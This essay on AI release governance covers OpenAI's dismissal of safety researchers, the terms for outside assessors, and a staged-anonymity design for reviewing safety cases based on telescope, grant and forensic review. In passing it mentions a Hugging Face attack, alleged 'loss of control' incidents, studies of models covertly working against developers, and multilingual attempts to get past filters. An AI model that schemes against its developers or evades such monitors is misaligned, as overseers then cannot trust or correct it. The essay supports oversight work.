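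Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing its intellectual property. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the two nonprofits that OpenAI had allowed to examine records of the attack. He wrote that the company said it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR, without giving details or putting anything in writing. Both statements appear in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

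Wang said that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. According to Financial Express, she said the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. She said she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately. The researchers also denied being the source of a leak to the technology news site The Information, and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives (Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

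OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In its public statement of 9 October, it said its investigation had found a breach of trust more serious than their letter suggested. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

That is a normal reason for an employer to give, but it means nobody outside the company can check the more serious part of the accusation. Wang accepts that she opened an email she shouldn't have seen, but she disputes how it happened and whether it was the real reason for her dismissal.

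The researchers' claim that former colleagues are now afraid to speak is hard to test. In their letter, they also wrote that employees no longer knew which kinds of contact with outside experts the company allowed. OpenAI replied that safety debates take place there every day and are often highly critical. Both sides had obvious reasons to describe the atmosphere as they did. KJZZ reports that METR, which might have noticed if employees had become more guarded, declined to comment on the dismissals.

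The fear could be real even if the dismissals were justified, because an employee who can't tell which of Korbak's conversations broke the rules has a reason to avoid them all. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) gives some protection. It classes retaliation as misconduct, lists AI safety among the subjects staff can report, and encourages them to report even when they aren't sure a concern qualifies. But somebody who answers an outside evaluator's question over lunch is not filing a report, and may doubt that the policy covers the conversation.

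OpenAI could find out whether people now speak up less by counting the written objections in its safety reviews before and after October 2026. Fewer objections might also mean that the models had improved, so it would help to compare teams that often work with outsiders to teams that rarely do. An anonymous survey would be quicker, but it would work only if staff believed it was anonymous.

### The terms for OpenAI's outside assessors

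Outside assessors don't depend on OpenAI for promotion, so they may raise objections that employees won't. Until recently, they saw little of the company. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes outside assessments as tests that confirm the company's claims about capabilities and safeguards or provide more evidence about them. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had remote access to the model and its unedited reasoning, along with OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire.

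The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack went deeper but was very short. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two people from METR and one from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. That is 18 person-days, compared with roughly four person-months for the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case. The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

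On 12 September 2026, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) set out why testers need such access. Outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before its public release, but a dangerous model could do harm earlier, while only company staff are using it. Many risks also depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. Testing the finished model reveals little about whether the company's monitors cover every use of it or how staff respond to a warning.

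The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November give the four assessors different subjects and terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, is still under discussion |
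| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment; no public results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Apollo can see relevant code, training data and records of reinforcement learning, and can question versions of a model saved partway through training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. An outsider would struggle to tell whether OpenAI was keeping that promise, since an unfavourable document may also contain trade secrets.

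Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms for an outside assessment. Transluce's staff will work on site and read many records from earlier training and tests, as well as safety case documents. OpenAI has to approve each staff member and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected the conclusions. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other information that isn't public.

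An unredacted version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take concerns to that committee directly. This may be the most valuable term in the agreement for release decisions, because it gives the people who oversee them a source of information that doesn't pass through the managers who want the release. OpenAI's board lacked such a source in 2022, if Hagey's account is right. The term's value will depend on whether the findings arrive before the model ships and whether the committee is willing to act on them.

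### Criticism of the terms

Critics mostly object that this is not what Altman promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to Boise State Public Radio, Korbak called the September promise an overpromise that OpenAI now wants to walk back quietly. Balesni wrote that outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements to their access during his last week at OpenAI, and that he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment (thezvi).

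Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work on its most advanced models, answered that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, and that these were the most important for testing its safety claims. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. thezvi thinks the programme plausibly meets the accord, and suspects that OpenAI mentioned the accord instead of Altman's pledge because the pledge went further.

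Much of the dispute is about who chooses the evidence. Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has selected, although it can suggest candidates. Suppose that 20 people know a training run well and three of them seriously doubt it. If Apollo interviewed five of the 20 at random, it would have about a 60% chance of meeting at least one doubter. If OpenAI chose the five it considered most reliable, the chance could be close to zero, even if nobody at the company meant to hide anything. Managers tend to recommend colleagues they trust, and they may trust people partly for sharing their views. Apollo's right to suggest names helps only if it can find out who the doubters are.

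Mother Jones argues that an investigation can't be truly independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors study and sets different terms for each of them. Mother Jones is not a neutral critic, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies. Some of the control it objects to is hard to avoid. A company can't let outside assessors publish the details of its security, and screening them for conflicts of interest can make them more independent. OpenAI's control over scope is harder to defend. The company acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment covers less than METR proposed in October. METR said then that outside experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

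OpenAI keeps some control over what is published after the assessors finish. Apollo can publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can limit how much of the supporting evidence appears, which could make it hard for other researchers to check how Apollo reached them (Infobae, *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan*, 2026). OpenAI's principles for outside assessment, published in September, also call for time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). Security researchers commonly give software companies time for fixes too. But if a company releases a model during that time, the public may learn about the problem only after it has started using the model.

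The four assessments also differ in how independent they are. thezvi thinks Goodfire's looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its research could still make OpenAI's models safer, but a safety case should not count it as an outside check the way it might count Apollo's or Transluce's.

The most serious gap for release review, which thezvi points out, is that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. They will examine models, tests and monitors, but even perfect test results would not show whether the reviewers had read them or whether an executive had pressed the reviewers to approve.

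Transluce may get closer to this in a second assessment, which it and OpenAI plan to carry out over about eight weeks in early 2027. The assessment would include information on how test results inform release decisions, though they have not settled the details. If Transluce could follow several decisions, including some uneventful ones, from the first test result to the final verdict, it could see who presented each case and whether reviewers changed their minds after hearing from someone senior.

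### Which cases become public

Outsiders learned of each of these cases for a different reason. Millions of people could see that GPT-4o was flattering them. The dispute about OpenAI's board came out after the directors removed a famous chief executive, and the three researchers published their own accounts. Outsiders would probably not have noticed a model with a subtler fault, a board that stayed on good terms with its chief executive, or an employee who signed an agreement and left quietly.

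Reviews can look worse than they are if outsiders hear about harmful releases more often than about releases that a company stopped. Suppose a company rightly stops 10 releases and wrongly approves two that cause obvious harm. If outsiders hear about both harmful releases but only one in ten of the stopped ones, they will know of two failures and one success, even though the reviews stopped five times as many bad releases as they let through. Reviews can also look better than they are, because a dangerous model that is approved but happens to cause no harm is never counted as a failure.

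Companies also influence what outsiders can publish. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol, but readers can't tell from the notice whether the teams changed anything. OpenAI was unusually candid about its mistakes when it explained the GPT-4o update, but it still chose what to explain.

All the cases above come from OpenAI, but this is poor evidence that its reviews are worse than its competitors', because a company that explains its mistakes gives critics more to criticize than one that says nothing. AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive public commitment from any frontier AI developer. At the time, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs. If staff at one company feel able to report 30% of serious problems and staff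 at another 5%, the first will appear to have six times as many problems, even if both have the same number.

Lawsuits may bring out documents that no company would volunteer. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and that the state's attorney general alleged the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". He also accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These are allegations, and prosecutors also select evidence. But a court can force a company to hand over minutes and emails, and the company's lawyers can submit documents the prosecutor left out.

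Status bias is among the problems least likely to surface in any of these ways. A reviewer who is lenient with the chief scientist's safety case may not realise it, and so would have nothing to leak. If the model causes no trouble, nobody has a reason to reread the review.

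## How anonymised review can keep the context reviewers need

Permanently hiding a presenter's name would also hide facts that reviewers need, such as whether the person who graded the tests stands to gain from the release. Grant agencies, forensic laboratories and committees that allocate telescope time face the same problem. Some hide identities until reviewers have recorded a judgement, while others show them from the start but limit how reviewers may use them.

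### Hubble: ranking the science before seeing the team

Astronomers who want to use the Hubble Space Telescope send proposals to the Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which runs its science programme. About 150 astronomers review the 1,100 to 1,200 proposals in a typical round, according to Physics Today's *Doling out Hubble time with dual-anonymous evaluation*. Since 2018 the reviewers have not known who wrote the proposals. STScI's *Dual Anonymous Proposals Guide for Reviewers* describes the procedure:

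1. Proposers refer to their own earlier work in the third person, as observations by "Smith et al." rather than by "us". They cite unpublished data as a private communication, so they can still use it as evidence.
2. Panels rank the proposals by scientific merit. If the discussion turns to who is on a team, the chair or a support scientist redirects or ends it.
3. After the ranking, the panel may read a statement of each team's expertise.
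4. If the panel agrees that a team lacks the expertise or resources to do the work, it can flag the proposal to the institute's director for possible disqualification, and it has to justify the flag.

The expertise check can count against a team but never in its favour. A panel can't move its tenth-ranked proposal up after discovering a Nobel laureate on the team. Flagging a proposal doesn't let a lower-ranked one take its place, so a reviewer has little reason to flag a rival to help a friend.

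Proposals to STScI led by men had consistently done better than those led by women. Before adopting full anonymity, STScI took the lead astronomer's name off the front page, then replaced first names with initials, then listed each team alphabetically. None of these steps significantly affected the outcomes. A company that only deletes the name from a safety case's title page should probably expect the same.

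In the first anonymous round, 8.7% of proposals led by women succeeded, compared with 8% of those led by men. The year before, the rates were 13% and 24%, according to *Hubble telescope test inspires changes to combat gender bias*. Women led 138 of the 489 proposals in the anonymous round, according to Mother Jones' *What Happens When You Double Blind Astronomers?* (2018), so about 12 proposals led by women and 28 led by men succeeded. One fewer success for women would have made the rates equal. The earlier rates seem to cover only 167 medium and large proposals, and a gap that wide would occur by chance alone about one year in eight.

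The older gender gap in acceptance rates is well documented, because Stefanie Johnson and Jessica Kirk analysed 15,545 Hubble applications from 2001 to 2018. According to Women in Academia Report's *Eliminating Names From Research Proposals Boosts Women’s Acceptance Rates* (2020), they found that gender bias disappeared once panels no longer knew applicants' gender. But only the last of those years had full anonymity, so the evidence that the gap existed is much stronger than the evidence that anonymity closed it.

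These figures are about gender, but a company worried about chief scientists would find figures on seniority more useful. Slides hosted by the European Space Agency (ESA) cover the first round of proposals for the James Webb Space Telescope, which was also anonymous. Senior women succeeded 17.8% of the time and senior men 14.4%, compared with 24% for women and 25.5% for men. Anonymity may have removed an advantage senior astronomers used to have. But Webb had no earlier round with named applicants for comparison, and only 45 of the proposals came from senior women. According to ESA/Hubble, some prominent scientists objected to Hubble's new system because they thought their achievements should not be overlooked.

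None of these results shows whether the panels chose better science.

### NIH: asking only whether the team is good enough

The National Institutes of Health can't easily copy Hubble's system, because federal regulations require its reviewers to evaluate the investigator and the institution (University of Kentucky). Instead, it limits how reviewers use names. NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework* applies to most research grant applications due from 25 January 2025. Reviewers used to score five criteria, including the investigator and the institution. They now give two scores from 1 to 9, one for the importance of the research and one for its rigour and feasibility. They say only whether expertise and resources are sufficient for the proposed work, and they must explain any gap.

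Reviewers therefore have nowhere to record that an applicant is famous as well as competent. The question also ties expertise to the proposed work, so a celebrated geneticist who proposes a clinical trial needs someone on the team who can run one.

An early analysis suggests that the answer about expertise has little direct influence on a reviewer's overall score. Reed (2026), in *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review*, reported a regression of the overall score on each judgement, holding the others constant, using a sample of 31,432 from the first round. One extra point on either of the two scored factors went with about half a point on the overall score (coefficients of 0.47 and 0.54). The coefficient for expertise and resources was 0.11.

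That doesn't show that reputation has lost its influence. A reviewer who admires an applicant can still give better scores for importance and rigour, just as Vernon Smith's name raised reviewers' ratings on every set question in the finance experiment. Reed cites a study of more than 123,000 applications under the old system, from 2010–2013, in which the investigator's score had a coefficient of 1.0 and the research approach score had one of 7.6. If reputation distorted NIH's verdicts then, it probably did so mainly through reviewers' opinions of the research, which the new form still asks for.

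NIH has one safeguard against this. Its staff read reviewers' written critiques and give feedback before the panel meets, according to NIH's *Progress on Implementation of the Simplified Review Framework* (2025). If a critique supports a high score for rigour by praising the applicant, a staff member could send it back.

### Forensic laboratories: a judgement before the context

Some of the information that might bias forensic examiners can't be withheld from them, because it is the evidence they have to compare. FBI examiners once declared themselves "100%" certain that a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombing belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, but it wasn't his. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, describe how the examiners studied Mayfield's prints alongside the one from the bombing without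 first analysing each alone, and how the colleagues who checked the match knew the first examiner's conclusion. An official inquiry found that confirmation bias had contributed to the error.

Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, proposed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking:

1. The examiner studies the mark from the crime scene alone, writes down what it shows and states how confident they are in each judgement.
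2. Only then does the examiner see the suspect's print.
3. The examiner may revise the first analysis, but only within limits.

An older version let examiners change anything as long as they documented it. Dror and colleagues objected that a documented change can still come from bias, and that documenting it only makes the bias easier to see. They suggested several limits. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to the first analysis but not delete from it. If an examiner wants to change a judgement they had been sure of, a second examiner who has not seen the suspect's print could review the change first.

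Somebody has to decide what the examiner sees and when. Thompson (2018), in *Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science*, studied the use of a case manager, who knows the whole context and passes on only what each task requires. Quigley-McBride and colleagues wrote a worksheet on which the case manager rates each piece of information from 1 to 5 for how strongly it could bias the examiner, how subjective it is and how irrelevant it is to the task. The examiner gets items with high ratings late or not at all. The researchers suggest rating a colleague's opinion of the same evidence 4 for biasing power, 3 for subjectivity and 5 for irrelevance, and the crime-scene sample itself 1, 3 and 1. Experiments informed these ratings, but another laboratory might rate the same items differently.

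Experiments show convincingly that context sways examiners, but there is much less evidence on whether revealing context in stages makes real casework more accurate. *Context Effects in Forensic Entomology and Use of Sequential Unmasking in Casework* reports a trial of 19 cases in Victoria, Australia. A laboratory in Costa Rica tried the method in its document section, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Costa Rica* (2025) gives no error rates and adds that very few laboratories have successfully introduced major measures against bias. According to *Decision-making at the crime scene*, it is still unclear how crime scene investigators could use the procedure, since they almost always know why they were called before they arrive.

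### A safety case in stages

An AI company could use staged disclosure, in which reviewers judge the content first and learn who wrote it afterwards. This would combine Hubble's late check of expertise, NIH's question about sufficiency and the forensic rules for changing a judgement. The example below is hypothetical, and no company is known to use this exact procedure.

A company wants to give paying customers access to a new model. The chief scientist's team submits a safety case, in which it claims that the model's filters reliably block requests for help with biological weapons. The team made 40 attempts to get past the filters, and 37 failed.

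The team sends the safety case and all its test logs to an intermediary who does not report to anyone responsible for the release. On a separate sheet, the team lists its members, their expertise and what each stands to gain. The intermediary replaces the names in the case with "Author A" and "Author B", changes "our work on the last model" to "an internal report on the last model", and deletes a sentence about the leadership's support for an October launch. The intermediary then adds that Author A designed the attacks, that Author B built the filters and graded the results, and that B's bonus depends on the release. A second person checks the edited version against the original.

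Five reviewers first judge the case separately. Before opening it, each writes down how the model might help somebody make a weapon. Each then reads the case, checks the logs, rates every component, lists defeaters and gives a verdict with a level of confidence. Reviewer 1 notices that only four of the 40 attempts used a language other than English and that three of those got through, so she refuses approval with high confidence. Reviewer 2 also refuses, because Author B graded B's own filters. The other three approve. The intermediary then locks all five reviews so that nobody can edit them.

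At the disclosure step, the reviewers see the names and the statement of expertise. They then answer NIH's question of whether the team has sufficient expertise and resources for the work. Reviewer 3 sees that the case describes two of the leaked answers as harmless, but nobody on the team has training in biology. He adds a defeater and changes his verdict to a refusal.

Reviewer 1 learns that the chief scientist led the work and now wants to approve, because the team "has always fixed gaps like this". She had been confident in her refusal, so the intermediary first sends her defeater to another reviewer who doesn't know who led the work. That reviewer finds that nothing in the case answers it. Reviewer 1 may still change her verdict, and the company records her reason, but the defeater stays open.

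The reviewers meet, discuss the written judgements and make a recommendation. The head of safety then makes and signs the decision, and has to answer each open defeater in writing. She delays the release until the team has made another 40 attempts in other languages and a biologist from outside the team has graded the results.

Reviewer 3 and Reviewer 1 both changed their minds after seeing the names, but only Reviewer 3's reason is relevant to a claim in the case. In an ordinary meeting, the panel might have heard that one reviewer had doubts and had since withdrawn them.

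The rule against deleting defeaters deliberately lets disclosure add an objection at any time but allows only evidence to close one. Hubble's expertise check is one-sided in the same direction, which suits the review of AI releases because a wrongful approval is a worse mistake than a wrongful rejection.

Under this design, reviewers still consider a good track record, but they see it only after searching every case equally hard. This avoids the lighter checking that trust can cause, and reviewers still get the information they would lose if names stayed hidden.

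### What to show, code or delay

Much of what reviewers need to know has nothing to do with who the author is. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lists context that the external reviewers lacked, even though they knew whose safety case it was. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case in its release decision, whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, which teams would use it, or what behaviour would make the case invalid.

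The table sorts the context of a safety case into three groups. Reviewers see some items in full from the start, some in a coded form that keeps the relevant fact but hides the identity, and the rest only after they have recorded a judgement.

| Item of context | Treatment | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The claim, its scope and the decision it supports | Show | Reviewers can't judge a claim without knowing what it covers |
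| The version of the model, with its tools and safeguards | Show | A test of an older version may not apply |
| Who will use the model and who will monitor it | Show | The danger depends on access |
| Every test result, including abandoned runs | Show | Reviewers need the failures as well as the passes |
| Time, budget and effort behind each test | Show | A model may pass because the testers hardly tried |
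| What would make the case invalid, and when it expires | Show | The model or its use may change after approval |
| Who designed, ran and graded each test | Code | "Author B" reveals self-grading without a name |
| Each author's access to logs and model weights | Code | Access limits what an author can know |
| Conflicts of interest | Code | A bonus matters whoever receives it |
| Earlier work by the same team | Code | A third-person citation keeps the evidence |
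| Names, job titles and teams | Delay | They invite deference and lighter checking |
| Expertise and track record | Delay | They are real evidence, but reviewers should search first |
| Other reviewers' verdicts | Delay | Reviewers tend to move towards scores they have seen |
| Launch date and support from leaders | Delay until the decision | They have no bearing on whether the claim is true |

A coded description hides an author's identity only if it is vague enough. "The executive responsible for the training run" clearly identifies one person. The intermediary could instead write that one author will gain personally from the release. Reviewers would then not learn how senior the author is until disclosure, although some would like to know this when weighing the conflict.

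The hardest decision is how much to reveal about an expert's background. If a safety case depends on an expert's opinion that a leaked answer is harmless, reviewers need to know whether the expert is a virologist to assess that opinion. The intermediary could disclose the qualification early, in coded form, and withhold the name and job title. Reviewers should treat an opinion that only a famous name could support as a defeater until somebody supplies the reasoning.

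### When reviewers can guess the author

A small release panel may recognise authors even more often than Google's code reviewers did. Watkins (2024), in *HST Cycle 32*, says that STScI's anonymised review is meant to make the team's identity ambiguous, not to remove every clue. STScI also asks reviewers not to spend time trying to identify the proposers.

Ambiguity about who wrote a case is harder to achieve inside a company, and language models may make it harder still. Authors have favourite phrases and particular ways of laying out an argument, and software could identify who wrote many anonymised papers even before current models existed. A reviewer at an AI company has a strong language model and perhaps years of colleagues' reports and messages. They could ask the model to compare a case with those texts and guess which of four team leaders wrote it.

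Before relying on anonymity, a company could measure the risk that reviewers will work out who wrote a safety case. It could give a model ten signed documents by each of four team leaders, then ask it which leader wrote each of 20 old, anonymised safety cases. Random guessing would get about five right. If the model got 15 right, the company should assume that a determined reviewer can also identify who wrote a case.

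A language model could also rewrite every case in one house style. That would hide some writing habits but might change the argument. For example, smoothing out the inconsistent wording of Google DeepMind's main claim would have removed a defeater. A fixed template with short factual answers is safer because it leaves less room for style. Cases that several people write together should also be harder to attribute to one person.

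Neither measure would stop a reviewer from recognising the project. For a company's largest model, most of the panel will know whose it is before they open the file. Staged disclosure then loses its anonymity, but the locked reviews, the record of changes and the rule about open defeaters still work. These mainly protect against pressure during and after the meeting. They do less about a reviewer who is lenient from the start, so the company should use reviewers who don't know the team for technical checks that don't need knowledge of the project.

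Before learning who wrote a case, reviewers should write down their guess and how sure they are. A junior engineer's case might pass because a reviewer mistook it for the chief scientist's, and the company would never find out without asking.

### Questions, exceptions and the intermediary

Anonymity gets in the way of conversation. A question that takes five minutes in person may take a day through an intermediary.

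The intermediary can reduce the delay by forwarding questions word for word and setting a deadline of a few hours. Every reviewer should see every written answer, so that an author can't give one reviewer a more reassuring version than another, as they could in a private chat. Written answers also leave a record of what the team claimed before release. Some problems still need people to look at the same screen. The reviewers could save those for a meeting after disclosure and add any defeaters that come out of it.

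Reviewers sometimes need the author's name immediately, for example if they suspect that the person who wrote the test also supplied the model with the answers, or if they find a security hole that somebody has to fix that day. They should be able to see the name after recording a provisional verdict and a reason. When Google's reviewers had a button that revealed the name, they mostly used it to get facts that the submission could have included. If an AI company logs ten requests for the same fact, the intermediary should include that fact in future cases. If one reviewer asks for the name every time, somebody should find out why.

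An intermediary who wanted a model released could cut an awkward sentence along with the names, or code a serious conflict of interest so vaguely that nobody noticed it. A company can limit this risk by choosing an intermediary whose pay and promotion don't depend on the release, and by having a second person check the edits. It can also show reviewers the original document at disclosure, so that they can see any difference that matters to the argument before the decision.

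Redaction also takes time, perhaps several days for a long safety case with logs. The intermediary would need to start while the team was still writing, or the redaction would fall in the last week before a launch, when everyone wants it finished.

Staging may also lead reviewers to defend a verdict they have written and locked, even if the context disclosed afterwards is a good reason to change it. Sticking to a mistaken approval is the greater danger, so reviewers should be able to change an approval to a refusal by writing down their objection, without first satisfying a second reviewer.

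### The organisation as author

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that the organisation, rather than a person, act as the author of a safety case. This makes sense for outside readers because the company makes the claim, controls the model and will still exist after the engineer who wrote the text has left. The company would also find it harder to disown a bad case as one employee's opinion.

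Inside the company, naming only the organisation as author ("by OpenAI" or "by Google DeepMind") removes individual names without any redaction, and gives a junior engineer's case the same byline as a vice president's. But it also prevents reviewers from seeing when the same person built and graded a test, so they need the coded list of roles as well. Nor does it prevent bias from the organisation's own reputation, which may have helped BAE Systems with the Nimrod safety case.

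The more serious worry is that anonymised review will leave nobody responsible for the safety case. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs make named managers accountable for it, and a company that removes their names could weaken one of the few incentives to write it carefully.

A company can keep a name on record without showing it to reviewers during their first reading, which makes the conflict smaller than it looks. Telescope reviews already work in a similar way, with panels ranking proposals without seeing names and a publicly named official making the final decision. STScI's *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection* (2026) states that the institute's director is the "Selecting Official" for Webb. The committee presented its recommendations to the director on 5 March 2026, and the institute announced the results eight days later.

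A company could keep three signatures for each release. The organisation would be the author on the title page, a named manager would sign the sealed sheet to confirm that the evidence is complete, and a different named person would sign the decision. The manager would be accountable if the team had left out failed tests, and the person who signed the decision would be accountable if the company released the model despite failures recorded in the file.

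The executive who writes a safety case should not also have the power to overrule its anonymous reviewers, because staged disclosure would then add little.

### How a company could test the design

The obvious test is to compare approvals with and without names, but a company has too few releases. Suppose that reviewers who see names approve 80% of cases, and the company wants to detect a fall to 65%. With the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number of reviews it needs in each group is

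(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.15² ≈ 135.

The first bracket comes from the two standards, the second measures how much individual verdicts vary, and the divisor is the square of the difference. Two groups of 135 make 270 reviews, which would take the company nine years at five releases a year and six reviewers per release. By then, its models and reviewers would have changed completely. A fall in approvals also would not show that the reviews had become more accurate.

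The company would get a faster and more useful answer by testing reviewers on old safety cases with planted flaws. An engineer who doesn't take part in the reviews could remove a failed test, cite a result from an older model or leave a key term undefined in some cases, and keep the others sound. Each reviewer would read some cases with the author's name visible from the start and others under staged disclosure. The company would then count how many planted flaws reviewers found under each condition.

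Suppose reviewers find 30% of planted flaws when they see names, and the company wants to detect a rise to 45%. By the same formula, the test needs about 160 chances to find a flaw under each procedure. Twenty reviewers would provide that many if each read two flawed cases per procedure, with four planted flaws in every case. Each reviewer could also read one sound case per procedure, to show whether false alarms rise too. If each of the resulting 120 reviews covers one section of a case and takes a day, the whole test takes about six person-months. The number of reviews needed should be somewhat higher, because a reviewer who misses one flaw is likely to miss others, though having every reviewer use both procedures partly offsets this.

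Some of the planted flaws should depend on context, such as an author grading their own work. If reviewers find fewer of these under staged disclosure, the intermediary's coding is hiding too much.

The test can also measure the effect of disclosing authors' names, provided the company knows how often reviewers change their minds anyway. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint experts who saw the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10% of the time. So a third set of reviewers should review their cases again without any new information. If 10% of them change their verdicts, while 25% of reviewers do so after seeing a senior author's name, the name probably accounts for the other 15 percentage points. The company could then check how many of those changes turned a refusal of a flawed case into an approval.

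Reviewers should get cases they have never seen, preferably from before they joined the company, because anyone who remembers how a model turned out already knows part of the answer.
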